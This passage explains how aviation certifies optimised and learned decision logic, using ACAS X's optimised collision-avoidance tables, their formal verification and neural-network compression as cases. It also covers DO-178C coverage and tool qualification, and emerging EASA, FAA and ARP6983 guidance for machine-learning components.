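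Acceptance tests can stop being an independent check if engineers use them repeatedly, because they become another stage of the search. Suppose they catch 99% of the wrong designs that pass the search's own tests, so a single wrong design has a 1% chance of being accepted. If engineers respond to each failure by submitting the next-best candidate, and the first 100 are all wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is accepted, assuming the tests catch each one independently. After a failure, engineers should find the cause, correct the evaluator, search again and write new acceptance tests. A regulator would need a record of every attempt, including the failures.

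Tests run during a search help remove bad candidates with little effort, but they cannot count towards a reliability claim. Even a design that passed a million tests during the search needs as much new, failure-free testing as any other.

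## ACAS X: collision-avoidance logic computed by optimisation

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when a collision looks likely. A computer, rather than engineers, produced its decision rules by working out the best action for each situation in a mathematical model and storing the results in a large table. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has nevertheless issued a standard under which manufacturers can build the system for airliners.

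### The rules it was designed to replace

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and pilots must follow its advice even if a controller tells them something else.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS first extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both pilots follow its advisories.

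Engineers added many rules to these steps to handle sensor errors and unexpected manoeuvres. Although people designed TCAS, it contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop both systems. The rules had also become very hard to change. According to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, a few changes for TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate.

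The rules also relied on pilots responding as expected. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. TCAS had issued an advisory to descend to the other aircraft and did not reverse it when the first aircraft also descended, and the two collided.

### How the optimiser fills the table

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The model has four parts.

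- A state describes the situation. For vertical advice, it consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation.
- The actions are the available advisories, including none.
- A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. It allows for random accelerations and for pilots who respond late.
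- Costs express what the designers want to avoid. A near-collision has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

The best action in a state is the one with the lowest expected total cost, counting everything that may happen afterwards. The Bellman equation expresses this:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

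Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the expected cost from s′ onward if the best action is chosen at each step.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. One step before the aircraft meet, the chance of collision is 3% without an alert and 0.5% with one. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 without an alert and 0.01 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.015 with one, so the system alerts, and the state's value V is 0.015.

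The computer then moves back one step. Suppose that from some earlier state, the aircraft will reach the state above half the time and a completely safe one otherwise. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075. Alerting immediately would have a penalty of at least 0.01, so the system waits. Working backwards like this from the moment of possible collision is called dynamic programming. It accounts for every possible path without listing each one.

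*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that the computation needed up to 10 million states, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. Nobody could review such a table entry by entry, but engineers can often explain its patterns. Plots of an early, simplified version showed a notch where the system delayed its alert when the aircraft were at almost the same altitude. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay made sense because it would soon be clearer which aircraft would end up higher, and an earlier alert might have sent the pilot the wrong way.

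In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the situation every second. Because sensors are imperfect, it assigns a probability to each of a set of possible states and uses these to average the table's costs. It then adds other costs, for example to prevent a descent near the ground, and selects the advisory with the lowest total.

### Tuning the costs

A missing or badly chosen penalty can make terrible advice optimal in the model. In one simulated encounter, an early version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. Holland and her co-authors raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Over 15 months, they went through nine rounds of adjusting penalties, recomputing the table and simulating the results.

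| Measure, compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals of advice | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The portion from near-collisions caused by the system itself fell from 1.62% to 0.81%. Holland and colleagues also report fewer alerts, but they give the reduction as 59% in their summary and 50% in their discussion, so its exact size is uncertain.

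The developers produced these figures in their own simulations, using the same sets of encounters that had guided the tuning, which is a weaker test than using fresh encounters. Overfitting was probably limited, because the team adjusted the costs rather than individual table entries and used more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones based on nine months of US radar data.

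The model's omissions are a bigger concern. The 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues had not modelled those approaches explicitly, because the aircraft are close together but normally safe. They developed a separate version, ACAS Xo, for such operations.

### From simulation to an approved standard

Rare events are as hard to measure in simulation as in testing. Engineers can use importance sampling to reduce the number of simulated encounters they need. This method generates dangerous encounters more often, then corrects for the excess in the count. For example, if a type of encounter appears 100 times as often in simulation as in real traffic, each one counts as a hundredth of an encounter.

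Researchers also used search to test prototypes of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how they used reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequences of events leading to a near-collision. Such a search can find problems that experts would not think to test for, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

Test pilots then flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns for ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS. The flights tested whether the simulator matched reality and whether pilots found the advice acceptable, but there were far too few encounters to estimate a rare collision risk. A later nine-month operational evaluation across the United States showed that the traffic alerts and the software for tracking other aircraft needed changes.

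RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards with industry and regulators, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that the standard, DO-385, contains the tables and working code in the programming language Julia. For TCAS, manufacturers had to write their own software from a long description of rules. After RTCA accepted ACAS X, the FAA issued a Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219, which sets out what ACAS Xa and Xo equipment must do. Manufacturers also need approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft.

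This arrangement splits the safety argument into two parts. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots' unions and other experts examined the performance of the shared logic before it became a standard, and other organisations evaluated it independently of the design team. Each manufacturer then has to show that its equipment implements the logic correctly, but doesn't have to justify every number in the table. DO-178C, aviation's ordinary software standard, still matters for the code that reads the table.

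*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), a study for the ACAS X team, had warned that the new approach would pose "a significant challenge for verification and certification". Katz and colleagues call the acceptance of this approach a significant step towards approving more complex decision-making systems. The precedent is narrower than that may suggest, because the table is fixed before flight, every manufacturer uses the same one, and an engineer can look up its advice for any situation.

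The system's role also made the evidence easier to collect. ACAS X has to reduce a risk that other layers have already made small, so a measured risk ratio of 1.48% is useful evidence. A flight-control computer that could crash the aircraft by itself would need evidence of far fewer failures. But ACAS X can cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, so its developers counted these separately.

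ACAS X has been approved but has not yet generally replaced TCAS. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still describes TCAS as the current system in commercial aviation and ACAS X as the next generation.

### Comparing the table with a proof

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University checked ACAS X without relying on its optimiser. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), they first described the positions and speeds at which each advisory would prevent a near-collision. They then proved these "safe regions" correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

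For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft reaches that speed in about 3 seconds. After *t* seconds, it has climbed about 25*t* − 39 feet. For an intruder flying level at the original altitude, the advisory is in the safe region if the aircraft climbs more than 100 feet before the two come within 500 feet horizontally. The aircraft gains 461 feet in 20 seconds, which is enough, but only 86 feet in 5 seconds, which is not.

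The proof covers whole future trajectories, but checking one table entry requires only simple arithmetic. Jeannin and his co-authors could therefore check all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in version 13 of the table, apart from one recently added advisory for multiple intruders.

With a three-second delay before the pilot responds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no advisory that the method could prove safe. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's choice failed the check but another advisory would have passed. Many grid points describe situations that rarely occur in flight, so these percentages are not collision probabilities.

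In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they will pass each other with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot immediately levels off, the two aircraft will come within 67 feet vertically about 20 seconds later. Engineers traced the problem mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and began improving that part of the system.

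The first proof assumed that the pilot would follow an advisory forever, so many other counterexamples were less serious cases in which ACAS X would have corrected its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defined a "safeable" region, in which a later advisory can still prevent a near-collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

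The ACAS X team used counterexamples to create new tests and improve the design. Its simulations had independently found a similar fault in the "do not climb" advice, but the proof let engineers check every grid point instead of waiting for a simulation to reach a bad one.

The result did not prove that ACAS X is safe. The model assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The comparison ignores the penalties that ACAS X adds during flight and does not check the spaces between grid points. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

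The spaces between grid points matter because ACAS X estimates costs there by interpolation, roughly a weighted average of the surrounding values.

| Advisory | Cost at left point | Cost halfway | Cost at right point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No advisory | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best choice is to climb at the left grid point and descend at the right one, but halfway between them the best choice is to issue no advisory. Checking only the two grid points would not reveal this.

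Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. Designers could penalise unproved advisories during the optimisation, add a similar penalty during flight, or use a run-time monitor to check the final advisory and replace it if necessary. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later addressed the assumption of a straight-flying intruder by treating the two aircraft as independent players in a game.

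### Replacing a table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), its horizontal logic uses seven variables and five advisories: weak or strong turns to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed. An early table took more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers.

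In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the ACAS X logic. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lost vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables and returns a score for each advisory. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up only about 2.4 megabytes.

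This compression introduced a new verification problem. Even if the original table is safe, an approximation of it can be accurate at every point engineers test and badly wrong elsewhere. These networks were a research prototype, whereas the approved airliner standard uses tables.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and their co-authors introduced Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of the networks over whole ranges of inputs. Each hidden unit uses the ReLU function, which returns *x* if *x* is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible on/off combinations. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by using linear constraints to rule out many at once, and it splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

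A tiny network can illustrate the method. Suppose its output is ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* between 0 and 3, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The solver searches for an input whose output is greater than 1. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit is off and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both units are on and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

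Reluplex checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks. The table gives five, with total computing time.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
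| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed | – |

Each property applies only within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex could therefore prove that a network gave sensible advice in a specified situation, but not that following its advice would prevent a collision.

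### Proving what happens after many decisions

Collision avoidance works in a loop in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and its new position becomes the next input. Genin, Papusha and colleagues note in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers had verified about 50 safety-related properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but that the effects of many decisions could still accumulate. They studied a simplified two-dimensional system to see whether safety could be verified even in principle.

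In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the loop for the 45 networks. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal turns, and an intruder that flew straight. These assumptions favoured the networks, but Bak and Tran still found starting positions from which the original networks guided the aircraft into a collision.

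The earlier proofs were still valid, because none of the properties they proved required that the whole sequence of decisions avoid a collision. A regulator who accepted the claim "formally verified" without reading the specification could easily have missed this.

### Floating-point gaps in the proofs

A proof can also fail to apply because computers round numbers. Most processors store them in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Rearranging the calculation as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

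Many neural network verifiers treat arithmetic as exact or do not fully account for rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that this can make the verifiers' guarantees false in practice. They searched near the boundary of what a verifier had certified for image-recognition networks and found images that the actual program misclassified, although the verifier's result had ruled out those errors. They also built networks to make another kind of verifier give wrong answers.

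In a collision-avoidance network, rounding matters most when two advisories have nearly equal scores. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders might then disagree, with one advising a left turn and the other a right. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a margin between the scores. For example, if they prove that the correct advisory scores better than every other by at least 0.01, and that rounding changes each score by no more than 0.001, rounding cannot change the choice. The rounding bound has to hold for the processor and software in use, and engineers have to check it again if either changes.

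The verifier can also have bugs or make rounding errors. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce a proof that a smaller, separate program checks, much as CryptOpt relies on a separate checker.

### How far network verification has come

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark for verification tools, and current tools can check many of the original properties in seconds. Recent rounds of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition have included much larger networks. The largest well-known one is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

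Difficulty depends on more than network size, because the properties checked for large image networks are usually much narrower. A typical one requires the classification to stay the same when some pixels of one picture change slightly. Proving this, even for VGG-16, does not show how the network will classify a different picture. Other competition problems are closer to engineering requirements, such as whether a small controller keeps a system stable or whether a network's plans for power generation stay within the grid's limits.

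Proofs that cover a wider range of inputs and longer sequences of decisions usually succeed only for smaller networks, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to what engineers can certify. Katz and colleagues expect systems that use neural networks to need new certification processes that consider the whole system around the network. The European aviation regulator EASA is addressing this in its rules for AI.

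Designers may also be able to avoid the network. The 2026 work on ACAS Xu compresses the system's tables with binary decision diagrams, which are branching graphs of choices that store repeated parts only once. Such a diagram can reproduce a table's advisories exactly, so engineers can check it against the original at every entry.

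## How aviation certifies software, tools and learned functions

Regulators could examine the ACAS X table once because every manufacturer uses the same one. Most airborne software has no such shared logic, so each developer has to produce its own evidence. Developers usually do this by following DO-178C, guidance that RTCA published in 2011 and that American and European regulators accept.

DO-178C assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives the developer must meet. Some objectives require checking by someone other than the author.

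| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft) | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

None of the objectives forbids code produced by a search, but a search-discovered routine can fail some of them. Which ones it might fail depends on the kind of program.

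### A search-found routine at Level A

Suppose an airliner's flight-control computer contains a routine that stops the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. Engineers search for a better version by scoring candidates in a flight simulator, and the highest-scoring one looks like this.

```
up_limit = clamp(max_up * (15 - alpha) / 3, 0, max_up)
if (pitch_rate > 4 && airspeed < 140)
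    up_limit = 0.8 * up_limit
```

Here `alpha` is the angle in degrees at which the wing meets the air. The first line reduces the largest nose-up command the pilot can give, from its full value at 12 degrees to zero at 15. The other two lines cut the limit by a further fifth when the nose is rising faster than 4 degrees per second and the aircraft is flying below 140 knots. Nobody asked for this extra reduction, but the search kept those lines because they raised the score.

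Under DO-178C, engineers turn the aircraft's requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They turn these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They trace every link in both directions. The first line of the routine passes because it implements a requirement to reduce the command between 12 and 15 degrees. The other two lines don't trace to any requirement. One objective of the code review is to establish that no code implements an undocumented function, so the routine fails the review, although anyone can read exactly what it does.

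Engineers could delete the two lines and accept a lower score. To keep them, they would have to write what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. They must send it to the team assessing the safety of the whole aircraft, and reviewers must confirm that the reason for it is correctly defined. A better score would not be an adequate reason. But the engineers could simulate flights with and without the lines, and might find that the extra cut stops the nose from overshooting 15 degrees when it is rising quickly. The safety team would then consider the opposite hazard, that a pilot pulling up sharply at low speed to avoid the ground would have a fifth less nose-up command available. The team might reject the lines because of this hazard, which nobody would have considered if the lines had been accepted without an explanation.

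Now suppose the winner is a neural network the size of one ACAS Xu network, with about 13,300 adjustable numbers. The only description detailed enough to write the code from is the list of those numbers. The code traces to that list, since each multiplication uses one number from it. Tracing fails between the list and the high-level requirements, because no one can point to the numbers that reduce the command between 12 and 15 degrees, or show by review that the network does nothing else. Writing a derived requirement for each number would not help, because no single number has a purpose that a reviewer could assess.

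Unreadable machine code is less of a problem when it also has a readable version. Engineers can trace the readable version to the requirements and then show that the machine code does the same thing, as they already do for compiler output.

### Structural coverage and its blind spot

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a part, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

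At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single yes-or-no comparison, such as `pitch_rate > 4`. A decision is the whole expression that determines which branch the program takes. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. For the two conditions in the routine, three tests are enough.

| Test | Pitch rate above 4° per second | Airspeed below 140 knots | Extra cut |
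| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pitch rate, and tests 1 and 3 only in the airspeed. Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, which two tests could achieve, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Those two tests would give the same results if the code mistakenly used "or" instead of "and", so they would miss an error that MC/DC would catch. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

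MC/DC suits the readable routine well. No requirement mentions pitch rate, so tests written from the requirements would probably leave part of the second line unexercised. The coverage gap would reveal that part even if the reviewers had missed it. But MC/DC does not show that 4, 140 and 0.8 are the right numbers.

The network's program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A single typical input runs every line and takes the one comparison both ways, so one test can achieve full MC/DC even though it provides almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs. CryptOpt's routines have no branches, so any single test covers them completely, and that coverage would be useless as evidence without the proof.

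The independence requirement also needs some interpretation. DO-178C says that the person who writes tests from the low-level requirements should not be the person who wrote the code. In a search, the evaluator's tests are part of development, so someone else has to write the tests used for certification. No DO-178C objective covers how many candidates a team tried before one passed. This omission mattered little when a programmer took days to revise a program, but it matters more when a search can supply another thousand candidates.

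### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proof to meet many objectives they would otherwise meet by review or testing. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs for the A380. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and developers must state and justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about code does not show that the processor matches the model.

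For the stall routine, a solver could quickly prove that the limit is zero whenever `alpha` is 15 or more. The unexplained lines don't affect this, since 0.8 times zero is zero. The solver could also prove that those lines never raise the limit. Neither proof covers the pilot who needs to pull up near the ground, because nobody wrote a requirement for that case.

DO-333 requires developers who use proof instead of measuring structural coverage to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing beyond them. A proof that a new routine is equivalent to a fully traced one meets the second condition almost automatically, because any extra behaviour would break the equivalence. Proving only a few chosen safety properties, however, does not rule out extra behaviour. This difference is large for a search-discovered design, although a developer could honestly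 call the design "formally verified" after either proof.

The theorem about the stall routine assumes that `alpha` is the true angle of attack, so the proof does not cover false sensor readings. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor.

### Hardware under DO-254

DO-254, which RTCA published in 2000, covers airborne electronic hardware. It classes an item as simple if comprehensive tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. Anything else is complex and needs evidence from throughout the design process.

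This definition depends on how completely engineers can check the item, not on who designed it or whether anyone can explain it. A search-discovered 8-bit adder would count as simple, since a computer can try every pair of inputs and standard analysis can establish its timing. Thompson's tone discriminator would not, even though it used only 32 cells, because it could malfunction in a warm room, which is a foreseeable operating condition. A 64-bit adder is harder to classify. It is arguably simple because an equivalence proof covers every input, but a regulator may prefer to treat it as complex and count the proof towards the extra evidence that DO-254 requires at Levels A and B. DO-254 lists formal methods among the ways to provide that evidence.

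### The tool has to be qualified or its output verified

The DO-178C clause on tools matters most for search. A development tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as DO-178C specifies. A companion document, DO-330, sets out five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Tool whose output becomes part of the software | Checking tool that also justifies skipping other steps | Checking tool that replaces only its own check |
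| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checking tool needs less evidence than a code generator because a faulty checker can only miss an existing error, while a faulty generator can put a new one into the aircraft. At TQL-1, developers have to document and test the tool about as thoroughly as Level A software. A few code generators have reached this level, and their users can skip much of the work of reviewing the generated code.

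A search that relies on a large language model cannot realistically reach TQL-1, because nobody can trace billions of learned parameters to requirements for the tool. But if engineers verify the search's output with a checker, only the checker needs qualification, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. CryptOpt already separates search from checking in this way. DO-254 has a similar rule for hardware tools, so chip designers can use unqualified synthesis software.

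Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed applying the same principle to AI tools. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities says that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs (EASA, 2026). Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The proposal allows for differences between areas of aviation, and the word "may" gives regulators some discretion. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work.

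The rule also covers tools that don't write code. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes Xcert AI, an EASA competition finalist that helps engineers work through certification requirements. If engineers use it to draft documents that they then check line by line, a mistake only wastes their time. But if they rely on it to confirm that no requirement is missing, it could hide an error, and EASA's principle would require them to qualify it.

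To verify the output "fully and independently", engineers cannot rely on the search's own evaluator or on only a sample of tests. The output must also meet the same objectives as any other code, including those on tracing. Under this rule, engineers don't have to trust the search, but they must still give a reason for the two unexplained lines in the stall routine.

Aviation's rules therefore make it easier to use search to find faster code than to find better behaviour. If engineers write a clear routine, trace it to its requirements and then search for faster code that does exactly the same thing, a proof of equivalence can let them reuse the evidence for the original. When they search for better behaviour, they have no reference for the new part and must write and justify its requirements afterwards. Better behaviour probably accounts for most of the commercial appeal of search in flight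 control, so the easier use may be the less valuable one.

### A standard for learned functions

A program found by search and then frozen is ordinary software once it is in the aircraft, and the AI that found it is a tool. A trained network that stays in the control loop is harder to fit into DO-178C, for the reasons in the stall example. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, formed a joint committee to write guidance for such networks, which SAE designates ARP6983 and EUROCAE designates ED-324.

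*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, contrasts conventional software, designed "by humans for humans", with a learned model, whose low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs. The committee's draft places the model inside a bounded unit, sets requirements for the unit's performance and data, and controls the process that produced the model, without restoring the direct trace.

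The first edition of the standard covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to Level C. Developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard assessment puts at Level A or B.

The amount of testing required supports the choice of Level C. The presentation describes safety in machine learning in terms of measured performance and acceptable error, and collecting such evidence is feasible only for modest targets. A major failure, the worst that Level C covers, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A thousand simulators running in real time could complete the failure-free testing for that target in under two weeks, but they would need about 342 years for the catastrophic-failure target. The shorter test would still be only as reliable as the simulator.

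A Level C model can sometimes contribute to a more critical function. ARP4754, the companion guidance for whole aircraft systems, allows developers to build one part to Level A and another to a level as low as C if the two are independent and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. For example, a learned controller built to Level C could propose commands while a simple, fully traced limiter built to Level A blocked dangerous ones. This works only if an error in the learned part cannot by itself cause anything worse than a major failure.

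The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and a study of what the technique would need is due in June 2027.

Reinforcement learning warrants separate treatment because it trains a model only against a score, which may reward something nobody wanted. In supervised learning, each labelled example has a right answer, so engineers can count the model's mistakes. However, a team could train a network by reinforcement learning, record its decisions and use them as labelled examples for a second network. The second network would meet the draft's description of supervised learning and could inherit all the faults of the first.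 Whether the standard prevents this depends on how strictly reviewers question where the labels came from.

### EASA's rules and the FAA's roadmap

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan describes the proposal as a set of general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its replies. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

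Until the rules are in force, developers can use EASA's concept papers, which are guidance and not law, to get an idea of what the agency will expect. EASA was already applying the first two papers to certification projects in 2023 through special conditions, which are extra requirements a regulator writes for a design with features the existing rules do not cover.

The papers replace some of the missing tracing with what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers define an operational design domain, the exact range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a learned version of the stall routine, this might specify ranges of speed, altitude, weight and flap setting. Developers also have to show that the training data represent that whole domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the other objectives, including measurable limits on how much worse the model may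 do on new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the model stays stable at the edges of its domain. It adds that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives.

The rulemaking builds on the second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. That issue did not cover reinforcement learning. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules) and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments on it closed on 12 August.

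*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a widened framework in which developers must show that the data, scenarios or knowledge behind a system are correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with situations it has not met before. The inclusion of scenarios matters for reinforcement learning, which usually has no fixed set of examples. A simulator generates the training experience, so a reviewer has to check whether it included gusts, icing and failed sensors and modelled them accurately. The reviewer also has to examine the reward. If it favours smooth flight and gives too little weight to stalls, more training will make the controller better at flying smoothly but not necessarily at avoiding stalls.

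Researchers are working on how to set out such an argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything, which is a much simpler system than an airliner.

According to the blog post, the proposed Issue 03 would also allow a system's assurance level to be lowered by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer, though never where its failure could be catastrophic. Designers of collision-avoidance systems like ACAS X could clearly argue for this reduction. The idea carries some risk because the evidence of improved safety would come partly from the same simulations and data that developers used to build the system, and a favourable result would reduce scrutiny of it.

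The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is less detailed. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. It also relies on industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 matters in the United States too.

### Proportionate evidence or no black boxes

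Manufacturers exert much of their influence through the standards committee, whose chairs come from Airbus and Thales. In its presentation, the committee argues for "proportionate rigor", meaning that the effect of a failure on safety should determine how much evidence developers produce. EASA agrees and calls proportionality a cornerstone of its framework. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, similarly says the purpose of the proposed rules is to ensure that any AI system meets suitable safety expectations, without defining the technology.

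The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems, whose workings nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as everything else. It also opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical uses. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the ECA and the international pilots' federation call for transparent and explainable systems that support pilots without replacing them.

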